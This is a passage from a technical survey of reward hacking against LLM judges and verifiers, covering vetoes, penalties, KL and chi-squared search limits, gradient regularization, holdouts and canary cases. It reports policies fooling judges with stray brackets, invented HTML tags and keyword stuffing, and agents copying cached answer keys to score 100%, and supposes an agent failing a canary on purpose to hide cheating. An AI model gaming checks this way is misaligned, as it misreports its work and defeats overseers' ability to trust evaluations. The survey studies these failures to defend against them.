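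The combination with fixed ranges did best in every column. A weighted sum of the two rewards gave almost none of this benefit. The best of three weightings beat the verifier alone by 0.4 points both on the checkable tests (58.7 against 58.3) and on one of the hard-to-check tests (61.4 against 61.0), where the combination with fixed ranges scored 73.2. Using a judge with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion slightly raised the score on the checkable tests and slightly lowered it on this hard-to-check test. When a second, weaker starting model was trained on checkable problems, the combination beat the better single reward by only about 2 points.

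Training with the judge alone was also unstable on hard-to-check problems. In one run, the judge's average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test was about 75% at step 50, below 20% by step 100 and near zero by step 150. The judge-only scores in the table presumably come from checkpoints before any such collapse.

The narrow range doesn't limit the judge in every group. If the verifier accepts four of eight answers and training uses GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, the judge can change an answer's advantage by only about 0.19. But if the verifier rejects all eight, the judge's scores alone determine the advantages. If the judge then overrates one answer and scores the other seven alike, the rewards are 0.05 for that answer and −0.05 for each of the others. The overrated answer gets an advantage of 2.47, the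 maximum for a group of eight.

This risk may be worth taking. In the experiments, grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones, perhaps because the verifier rejects many answers that are right or nearly right. The risk is greatest early in training on hard problems, when most groups contain no accepted answer.

### Rubric items with a veto

Many qualities have no exact test, so some teams give certain rubric items a veto and let a language model decide whether an answer violates them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, multiply the ordinary rubric score by the verdict on every veto item:

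$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{k} s_k$$

Here r is the share of rubric items the answer meets, and s_k is 1 if the answer complies with veto item k and 0 if it doesn't. With ten items, an answer that violates only the veto item would score 0.9 under plain averaging and beat an honest answer that meets six. With the veto, the violating answer scores 0.

The system adds these rubric items during training. A judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1 and looks for exploits. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script," and the policy returned Python code. The system then added an item requiring a broadcast script.

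Li and colleagues compared this veto with weighted averaging on a 7-billion-parameter model. The veto raised the score from 3.4 to 5.3 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and from 80.8 to 82.9 on InfoBench, which tests instruction following. These modest gains depended on adding the right items. When the judge had to find exploits without the reference answers, human reviewers agreed with 67.1% of its decisions, compared with 99.1% when it had them, and the InfoBench score fell to 77.4. Ordinary rubric training without the added items scored 81.2. A mistaken veto can do more harm than a mistaken item in an average because it wipes out the whole reward.

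Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, use a gentler veto. Their main judge, a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes, scores generated images. After examining 205 failures of a trained model, they found two recurring exploits, garbled text that nobody had requested and photorealism where the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each. If z is the judge's score relative to the average image in the batch and v is 1 when a detector finds an exploit, the veto changes the score to

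$$\bar z = z - v\max(z, 0)$$

The veto lowers a flagged image's score of 2 to 0 but leaves a score of −1 unchanged, so it never raises a score. Images also get no extra reward for avoiding the exploit. Adding a reward for passing the detectors instead gives the policy another score to exploit.

A separate judge compared the trained models' images with the base model's on 1,000 prompts. With the veto, the trained model won 63.5% of comparisons, against 52.6% when passing the detectors earned a separate reward. With a different preference judge in training, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. Applying the vetoes to every prompt, including prompts that asked for photorealism, lowered the first result to 55.9%. (The paper's text gives a larger loss, but that figure matches the comparison with the additive reward.)

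However, the veto did not improve on using no detectors. The run without detectors won 64.2% with the first preference judge and 58.1% with the second, and its differences from the veto runs were well within the noise. The model trained with vetoes won more often on clean text and faithfulness to the prompt, but it also had more clear losses to the base model, 234 against 204. Averaging the weights of the two models gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%. Ban and colleagues used a single random seed throughout.

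The multiplication in these systems is mechanical, but its inputs are verdicts from language models. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct kept accepting empty openers such as "Solution" even though it had reference solutions for comparison. The same model grades the veto items in Li and colleagues' system. A veto that relies on such a model limits a violation's effect on the reward only if the model detects the violation.

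### A veto or an adjustable penalty

A penalty reduces the reward for a violation instead of canceling it. If an exploit raises the judge's score by 3 and the penalty is 2, the exploit still increases the reward by 1. A developer can raise the penalty, but the right size may change as the policy finds better exploits.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, describe both a fixed penalty and one that adjusts itself. They first train a model to reconstruct the reward that a policy seems to have learned, then divide that reward into a clean part and a part that comes from features associated with known exploits. The fixed version subtracts η times the exploit part, where the developer chooses η. The adjustable version maximizes the clean part while keeping the average exploit part H at or below a limit ε. After each step it updates the penalty's weight λ:

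$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + a\,(H - \epsilon)\right)$$

Here *a* controls how fast the weight adjusts. With *a* = 0.1, a limit of 0.2 and a current average of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.03. Once the average drops below the limit, the weight falls. Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted the weights on their reward components similarly. Beigi and colleagues usually set the limit at 10% to 20% of the exploit part's original average.

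The adjustable penalty removes the need to guess η, but its guarantee applies only to the average, and only once training has converged. For example, a policy meets an average limit of 0.2 if 90% of its answers have an exploit part of 0 and the other 10% have 2. A veto, by contrast, acts on every flagged answer from the first training step.

A penalty works better than a veto when violations are a matter of degree or when the detector makes mistakes. For example, some extra length may be useful, and a veto on length would need an arbitrary cutoff. When every answer in a group violates the rule, a penalty still separates bad violations from mild ones, whereas a veto that multiplies the reward by zero gives them all the same score. A veto makes more sense for something that is never acceptable, such as leaking an answer key, as long as its test rarely flags honest answers.

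The experiments don't show whether a veto works better than a penalty. Ban and colleagues tried only one weight for their additive reward, and Li and colleagues compared the veto with averaging. A well-adjusted penalty might have narrowed the gap in either case.

### Unlisted exploits

Hard checks catch only the failures someone thought to list. The two worst cases from Wahi's loops could have passed all four checks. The keyword-stuffed preamble takes one edit, mentions no tools and doesn't change the output format. Deleting the tax rules might also take only one edit. Both changes raised the measured pass rate, so the rerun would have kept them, and only the Teacher could have flagged them. Wahi's table of safeguards lists three of the eleven kinds of failure as having no mechanical remedy.

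A team can add a check after discovering an exploit, as Ban and colleagues did. But by then training has already rewarded the exploit, and the policy may move to another, as it did within 20 steps when Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern. A check can catch exploits nobody anticipated if it specifies what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The parse-and-contract test accepts only the declared output format, so it doesn't need a list of ways to break it. Likewise, an exact match with an answer key rejects an empty opener or a stray symbol.

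### Good work that fails the check

Checks that specify what is allowed tend to reject more good work. Tao and colleagues ran three rule-based verifiers on 750 answers to problems with awkward answer formats. The verifiers accepted at most 1.6% of wrong answers, but only 10%, 39% and 68% of right ones. One could reject an answer over punctuation. At its most lenient setting, the judge accepted 92% of right answers but also 46% of wrong ones.

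Such rejections can remove nearly all the benefit of a training run. After training on hard-to-check problems with only the verifier, which almost never accepted a wrong answer, the model scored 47.4 on the checkable tests, slightly below its starting score of 48.2. Training on the same problems with only the fallible judge raised the score to 55.1.

In Wahi's loop, a mistaken rejection does far less harm. In the 100-case run, the Critic, the Optimizer and the Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite used about 45 million. A rejection before the rerun therefore wastes less than a thousandth of the tokens needed to evaluate a bad patch. A team could also easily prevent needless rejections like the two for extra examples by storing each limit in one file and using it for both the Optimizer's instructions and the check. The larger risk is that three mistaken rejections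 in a row make the system abandon a useful change.

### Qualities without an exact test

No program can decide whether a contract clause is fair or an explanation is clear. Teams can still use a program to check part of such a task, such as whether every quotation in a review appears in the contract, and leave the rest to a judge. The check protects only the part it covers, so a model can still quote the contract accurately and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

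Training on checkable problems may also help on problems that are hard to check. Tao and colleagues got their best score on hard-to-check tests, 66.3, by training on checkable problems only. But those tests were mathematics problems with known answers, and they were hard to check mainly because the same answer can be written in different forms. The score is therefore weak evidence about contracts or essays, where even experts may disagree about the right answer.

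## Can the damage be bounded by limiting how far the optimizer searches?

Unlike most hard checks, a limit on the search doesn't require a list of exploits, because it caps how much more likely optimization can make any output. If an exploit is rare before optimization, a strict enough limit keeps it rare afterward, whatever score the judge gives it.

### Quantilizers

The clearest guarantee comes from the quantilizer, which *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) credits to a 2016 paper by Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that a team already trusts, such as the answers of a model in current use, ranks those answers by the judge's score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For q = 0.01, a system can draw 1,000 answers and pick at random among the ten with the highest scores.

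This procedure multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/q. For any cost c(y) that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the cost under the base distribution π₀:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

Suppose one answer in 1,000 causes a harm of 1 and the rest cause none, so the average harm is 0.001. If the optimizer picks at random from the 1% of answers the judge ranks highest (q = 0.01), the expected harm is at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. It reaches that limit if the judge ranks every harmful answer at the top, because harmful answers then make up a tenth of the top 1%.

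The guarantee holds for any judge, but it depends heavily on the base. At a base harm of 0.02, the limit is 2, which is useless if harm can't exceed 1. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 does harm, a team would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that an output is equally harmful however often the system produces it.

The factors multiply when selection repeats, so two rounds with q = 0.1 allow a hundredfold increase. Wahi's prompt optimizer builds each patch on the previous ones, so a team has no fixed, trusted base to apply the formula to.

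Best-of-K has a similar limit. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the K draws, so its probability grows at most K-fold. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If a team draws 10,000 answers instead, the quantilizer picks at random among the top 100 and keeps the limit at a hundredfold, while best-of-10,000 raises it to ten-thousandfold.

### A limit from KL divergence

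Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much an output's probability can grow, but trainers can estimate the KL divergence from the starting policy. That is enough to guarantee a bound on the damage if the judge's error e(y) always lies in a range of width C.

Let A be the set of outputs that the new policy π writes more often than the starting policy π₀. Optimization has moved a probability of π(A) − π₀(A) into this set from other outputs, and each such move changes the error by at most C. So

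$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] \le C\,\big(\pi(A) - \pi_0(A)\big)$$

The KL divergence between the policies is at least as large as the divergence for the yes-or-no question of whether an output is in A. For yes-or-no questions, a standard inequality, which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use in one of their proofs, puts the divergence at no less than twice the squared difference in probability. Combining the two steps gives

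$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e] + C\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$$

Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, so C = 1, and the average error at the start is 0.05. A policy 0.08 nats away has an average error of at most 0.25. At 2 nats the bound is 1.05, which is uninformative because errors cannot exceed 1.

The formula is somewhat loose, but even a tighter one would not give a useful guarantee at 2 nats. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the starting policy's answers, a policy 2 nats away can produce such answers about 82% of the time, and a policy 3 nats away can produce them every time. The guarantee is therefore useful only for policies that stay very close to the starting policy.

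The formula also shows why a cap and a search limit work best together. If true quality lies on a fixed scale, capping the judge's score keeps C small, and limiting the search keeps the divergence small. A policy under a cap alone can still make the largest possible error every time, and if there is only a search limit, a rare answer can score high enough to outweigh its rarity.

### Heavy-tailed errors

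*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this last failure can occur despite a KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the judge's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that average within that limit.

The proof raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, for a constant c, and then lets t grow. For example, c could be 10, and the starting policy could produce scores above t with probability 1/t³.

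| Threshold t | Starting probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats |

In both rows the average score rises by more than 10. The second policy writes the overrated answers less often, so it stays closer to the starting policy and incurs a smaller KL penalty. Its true quality hardly changes, because 99.99% of its answers are ordinary. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same construction with t = 20 would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats from the starting policy.

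Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and that quality has no upper limit. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. The heavy-tailed result shows only that bad policies exist, not that training would find them.

To see which case applies, they examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for strings with high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats and raised its average score by less than 0.03. The tails therefore seem light in these two models, though 16,000 answers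 are too few to reveal much about errors that occur once in a million.

Bounding the reward rules out this failure, but only if the bound applies to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the policy's average score doesn't work, because a policy can then approach the maximum with a few extreme answers while keeping the KL penalty near zero and leaving its other answers no better.

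### Other measures of distance

The chi-squared divergence punishes this kind of move more heavily:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, so it becomes large when a very rare output becomes much more common, even if that output remains uncommon. In the example above, it rises from about 100,000 in the first row to about 10 million in the second, while the KL divergence falls.

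It also gives a guarantee that needs no cap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}$$

so it is enough to know the judge's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. For best-of-16 the chi-squared divergence is at most about 7.3. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary answers, the limit on the share of wrongly accepted winners is 0.64. The KL formula gives 1.01 for the same case, and the true worst case is 0.56.

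Laidlaw and colleagues use this distance in a broader theory of reward hacking. They assume that the judge's score and the true reward have a correlation r above zero on the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the score leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. To see how distance enters, split the judge's score into a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. If G is the gain in the judge's score and G* the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy, then

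$$G^* \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the judge's score has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. A less reliable judge needs a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as σ√(1−r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's score. A correlation measured over a whole dataset can be misleadingly high for this purpose.

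For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also compare policies by the situations they reach instead of only by their actions. A driver who turns the wheel slightly differently for a moment barely changes the distribution of actions but may leave the road. They tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and language-model training. In all four, penalizing differences in the situations reached gave a higher true reward than penalizing differences in actions. The chi-squared penalty was usually less sensitive than the KL penalty to the choice of coefficient. Estimating these differences requires training another network to tell the two policies' behavior apart.

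### Best-of-K with a budget or a pessimistic rule

The simplest way to limit best-of-K is to keep K small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on regret with two parts. One falls in proportion to 1/K, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as ε√K, where ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, because a larger sample also contains more answers that the judge badly overrates. A team should stop increasing K where the two parts balance, but that point depends on the prompt and on quantities the team seldom knows.

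In the worst case, even with the best K, the regret of best-of-K shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas an ideal rule's regret shrinks as ε. Reducing the judge's error by a factor of 1,000 would then reduce the regret of best-of-K by a factor of 100 and that of the ideal rule by a factor of 1,000.

Huang and colleagues reach the better rate with a pessimistic rule that limits how much any answer's probability can grow. It gives an answer with score r the weight

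$$w = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and chooses λ so that the average weight over the sample is 1. It then goes through the answers at random, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The rule comes from maximizing the judge's score minus a chi-squared penalty, and a larger β makes it more cautious.

Suppose a judge scores a quarter of a model's answers 0, half 1 and a quarter 2, except for one answer in 8,000, an exploit that it wrongly scores 9. Best-of-8,192 returns the exploit 64% of the time. With β = 0.25, λ comes out at about 1, so an answer scoring 2 gets a weight of about 4 and the exploit gets about 32. The pessimistic rule therefore returns the exploit about 32 times in 8,000, or 0.4% of the time, and otherwise returns an answer that scored 2. Drawing more answers doesn't change those odds. But best-of-16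 would return the exploit only 0.2% of the time and would nearly always find an answer scoring 2. In this example, the pessimistic rule is safer than best-of-K with a badly chosen K, but it doesn't beat best-of-K with a well-chosen one. Its guarantee also assumes bounded scores, since a high enough score would give the exploit nearly all the weight.

The experiments are consistent with this. For four reward models, the table shows how much selection changes a small model's accuracy on GSM8K, as a percentage of its accuracy without selection.

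| Judge's parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The pessimistic rule prevented the loss with the weakest judge and made little difference with the two largest. The comparison favors the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β but did not tune K. Many of the differences across their three benchmarks were not statistically significant. They suspect that tasks with a single correct answer suit best-of-K unusually well, and that grading whole proofs might show larger differences between the methods.

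### Stopping early and staying near the judge's data

Early stopping limits the search by ending training at the checkpoint where true quality is highest. It sacrifices no true quality when the optimizer has already passed the peak, but it requires frequent quality measurements from a source other than the judge. They need to be frequent because quality can fall quickly. In the unstable run by Tao and colleagues, accuracy collapsed within 50 training steps.

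Stopping early doesn't fully replace a KL penalty, because a policy may pick up bad habits before its overall quality peaks. Ackermann and colleagues trained models of three sizes on general instructions and stopped every run early according to its win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. Training without a penalty left the smallest model's win rate at 12.8%, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.9%. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 26.3% to 44.2% without the penalty and to 52.8% with it.

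Another approach limits which answers the policy may give, instead of how far it may move from its starting point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that a KL penalty pulls the policy back even from answers the reward model can judge well. Its method learns which tokens are plausible at each point, given the answers in the reward model's training data. During reinforcement learning, it assigns the lowest possible value to implausible tokens and leaves the other values unchanged.

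Some evidence supports the restriction. The reward model agreed with a stronger one on 75.9% of comparisons when a policy's answers contained only plausible tokens, and on 58.1%, not far above chance, when they contained implausible ones. But a judge that is wrong in about a quarter of familiar cases still leaves a policy many errors to exploit. The method also needs the judge's training comparisons, which a team doesn't have if it simply prompts a general language model to act as a judge.

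### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues drop the distance limit altogether. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the judge's score, where a small change to an answer, such as an extra bracket, changes the score a lot. A real improvement should survive small changes. Their method therefore maximizes

$$J - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where J is the policy's average score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the training code computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. It reuses the same answers both times, so the extra cost is small. In one setup, updating the weights took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

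The experiment most relevant to LLM judges trained two small Qwen models as policies on GSM8K. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. The policies also earned smaller rewards for correct formatting. Other runs replaced the judge with an exact check. The table gives percent accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Exact check, 0.5B policy | Exact check, 1.5B policy |
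|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the policy quickly learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger policy ended up far worse than it started. The KL penalty and the gradient penalty both prevented that collapse, and the gradient penalty gave clearly better results. For the smaller policy, the KL penalty improved accuracy by only 3.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. Even with the gradient penalty, training with the judge ended 8 to 15 points below training with the exact check.

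The KL guarantee doesn't explain why the KL penalty succeeded with the larger policy. With a judge's reward of up to 2 and a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty would exceed the largest possible gain from the judge only after the policy had moved 40 nats. The comparison between penalties isn't entirely even, because Ackermann and colleagues tried a second learning rate for the gradient penalty, though they tuned neither penalty's strength for this task. The results for the larger policy also come from single runs.

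A gradient penalty can make up for a weaker judge. The smaller policy reached about the same accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and the penalty as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge without it. The smaller judge saved little time, since its run took 84 minutes on eight GPUs and the other took 88.

The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. The proof assumes that answers vary continuously and that similar answers have similar true quality, but changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The proof also doesn't rule out an exploit on a broad plateau. For example, a judge that overrates all long answers might give nearly the same score when one of them changes slightly. Ackermann and colleagues saw no such case, but they warn that the penalty could encourage reward hacking if one arose. In their run without the penalty, the gradient grew as the policy began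 to fool the judge. That growth could serve as a warning sign, but an exploit on a plateau might not produce it.

### What the limits cost

A limit on distance restricts real improvements as well as exploits. If only one in 10,000 of the base model's answers is right, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will return a right answer at most 1% of the time, even with a perfect judge. The KL penalty caused a similar loss in the training runs with an exact check, where it lowered the smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, though the larger policy lost only half a point. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the KL penalty for tasks with exact checks, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it.

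The limit can also move with the policy. In a reference reset, the trainer periodically replaces the starting policy in the KL penalty with the current one. On a summarization task judged by a stronger reward model, resets raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Three of the four models tested gained, and the fourth lost half a point. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter optima, since weakening the ordinary penalty did not match it. But the policy's total distance from its original starting point can grow with every reset, so the trainer loses the guarantee that came from limiting that distance.

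Some methods may also get more improvement from the same distance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average score that any policy could reach at each KL divergence, for one safety task and one summarization task. Best-of-K came close to that maximum throughout, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. A team with a fixed KL limit might therefore do better with best-of-K, though it would have to generate K answers every time. However, the comparison used the judge's own score, and a method that raises this score efficiently may be just as efficient at exploiting the judge's errors.

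Search limits also can't fully make up for a bad judge. Huang and colleagues prove that for any way of selecting answers there are cases where it falls short of a better policy by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where χ² is the distance from the base model to that better policy and 1 + χ² is at least 16. With ε = 0.1 and 1 + χ² = 16, the shortfall is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many answers the system draws. Lowering that floor takes either a more accurate judge or a base model that already writes good answers more often.

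## Can held-out tests and planted cases show that the judge has been fooled?

Caps, panels, hard checks and search limits act before or during optimization. A team can also measure results after a change and undo the change if they got worse. These measurements can reveal a fooled judge only if something other than that judge grades the results.

### Rerunning the cases

Wahi's loop reruns the training cases after each patch and undoes a patch that lowers the pass rate, unless the Optimizer can repair it. This step caught more harmful patches than any other check in his log.

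The rule keeps patches that tie the previous result, and rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the number of passes by at most one, so a patch that breaks one case can look harmless. These small losses can't keep adding up on the training cases if the system compares each result with the last one it recorded. If the recorded number of passes starts at 60 and never drops, the true number should stay at about 59 or more, however many patches the system applies.

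The grading is a more serious weakness. In the two free-form contract suites, a patch that fools the LLM judge also passes the rerun. The compliance suites are less exposed because an LLM judges only the agent's explanation. A program compares the agent's yes-or-no classification with the human reviewer's and measures how much the passage the agent quotes overlaps with the one the reviewer flagged.

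Grading by program also produces errors. Wahi's overlap measure divides the number of tokens shared by the reviewer's flagged passage and the agent's quote by the number in either, and a case needs at least 0.5 to pass. If the reviewer flagged 40 tokens and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 0.45 and a correct answer fails. An optimizer could raise the pass rate by making the agent quote more boilerplate.

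### A frozen holdout

Rerunning the training cases can't show whether an improvement is general or memorized, because the optimizer has seen those cases. A team also needs a holdout, a set of test cases hidden from anything that proposes changes. Wahi's system runs the whole suite once, then splits it into training and test parts with similar shares of passes and failures, and keeps that split for the rest of the run. After each iteration, the Orchestrator reads only the total test pass rate, not the individual failures. It records a warning if the training pass rate rises but the test pass rate doesn't. Suites with fewer than 20 cases get no holdout, which rules out seven of the ten suites.

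On the 100-case suite, one optimization run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 test cases. (An appendix limits the test set to eight cases, which conflicts with the 19 reported here.) Wahi thinks the similarity between the two gains is unlikely to be a coincidence, and says this is the only suite where he would defend a claim of generalization.

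The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. A rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is two cases, and a rerun alone can account for one. The similarity of the two gains also means little, because gains on 19 cases come in steps of about 5.3 points. If the new prompt were no better than the old one on unseen contracts, and exactly two test results changed, each would be as likely to improve as to worsen, so both would improve a quarter of the time. If four results changed, the chance that at least three improved, which would also give a net gain of two or more, would be 5 in 16.

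The other problem, which more test cases would not solve, is that the same LLM judge grades the free-form output in both parts of this suite. A prompt that exploited the judge's errors would raise both pass rates by similar amounts. The parallel rise is therefore some evidence against memorization, but not evidence that the judge was right. This is Lambert's distinction between overfitting and over-optimization. To detect a fooled judge, a team could have people grade the 19 test answers before and after optimization. If the judge's pass rate rises and the human pass rate doesn't, the optimizer has probably found an error in the judge.

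A holdout is also useful when a team tunes the judge itself. One of Wahi's judges matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only about 41% of the other 39, as calculated from its 51.9% match rate across all 54. Some of the gap may come from the labels, since a model produced the reference scores for those 39.

### Canary cases

A canary case is a test case that no honest system can pass. Wahi got the idea from a mistake in the 47-case contract suite, where one reference answer required the agent to flag a single period in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation.

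In early runs, agents could read stored evaluation results that contained the expected answers, and they copied the answers. The runs scored 100%, even on the impossible case, which exposed the copying. Wahi then removed the stored results and the agents' file tools and reran the suites.

| Suite | Cases | With access to cached answers | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
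| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

The smallest suite shows why a canary is useful. The clean agent failed only one case there, so without a canary a perfect score could have looked like a modest improvement. The gaps in the table may slightly overstate the cheating, because the clean runs also removed tools that agents could use honestly, and some agents timed out without them.

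Wahi now recommends one canary per suite, with an audit whenever a suite scores 100%. It would be safer to audit whenever an agent passes the canary, whatever its total score, because an agent that copies answers on only some cases may never reach 100%. If it copies on 30% of cases at random, one canary has a 30% chance of catching it, and five have an 83% chance.

Unlike a list of forbidden phrases, a canary detects cheating even when the method is unknown. It could also expose a trick that makes an LLM judge accept almost anything. If a judge accepts a lone "{" on 63% of problems, as one of Lyu and colleagues' judges did, and accepts it at the same rate and independently on each canary, an agent that always answers "{" would pass at least one of three canaries 95% of the time. But an agent using a trick that earns only a little extra credit would usually still fail the canary.

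A canary works only if the optimizer never sees it. If it is among the training cases, the Critic will report it as a failure and the Optimizer may write a rule to pass it, such as an instruction to flag periods in preambles. An agent could also recognize the canary and deliberately fail it while cheating on the other cases. Wahi has not observed this, but he acknowledges it would defeat the method.

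### How a holdout wears out

An optimizer that sees only its total score on a holdout can still learn about the answers, though more slowly than if it saw the result for each question. Suppose a holdout has 100 yes-or-no questions and an optimizer submits 200 answer sheets filled in at random. It keeps the sheets that score above 50, about 92 of them, and answers each question by majority vote among those. The kept sheets average about 54 correct answers, and because their small advantages add up, the majority vote gets about 80. On new questions, it would still get only about half right.

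The majority vote's holdout score is 30 points off because the optimizer built that candidate using the earlier candidates' scores. If the team had fixed all 200 candidates in advance, a standard inequality would put every holdout score within about 21 points of its true value, with 95% confidence.

A single run of Wahi's loop probably does little to wear out the test set, because it has about five iterations and the test score triggers warnings without deciding which patches stay. Wear would become a problem if the team ran the loop many times with different settings and kept the run with the best test score. Drawing a new split for each run would be worse if the runs started from an already optimized prompt, since cases that had shaped the prompt could end up in the new test set.

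### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and adjust them to the scores they get back. The organizer announces a new best score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

In the example with random answer sheets, the announced score might start at 50 with a margin of 10. A random sheet has about a 3% chance of reaching 60, so at least one of the 200 almost certainly will. To raise the announced score again, a sheet would have to reach at least 70, and the chance that any of the 200 does so is below 1%. Nearly every sheet therefore gets the same reply, and the optimizer can't separate the slightly lucky sheets from the unlucky ones. The announced score ends up just over 60, which is still too high but much better than 80.

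The rule hides real improvements smaller than the margin until several of them add up to it. On Wahi's 19 test cases, a margin of three cases would have hidden the two-case gain.

Blum and Hardt proved guarantees for the rule that hold even when entries depend on all earlier replies. They also tested it on submissions from a real competition and against deliberate attacks. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of cases. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved this to n^(−0.4) with a randomized version. Halving the bound takes eight times as many cases at the first rate and about 5.7 times as many at the second, compared with four times as many for a holdout used only once.

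The rule also assumes that one record covers all entries. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Parallel optimization runs that share a holdout but keep separate records would probably cause the same problem, so a team should keep one record for all of them.

### The reusable holdout

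The Ladder tracks only the best score. A team that wants an estimate for every candidate can use the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's average on the training cases with its average on the holdout, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and uses one unit of a fixed budget B. It stops returning estimates when the budget runs out.

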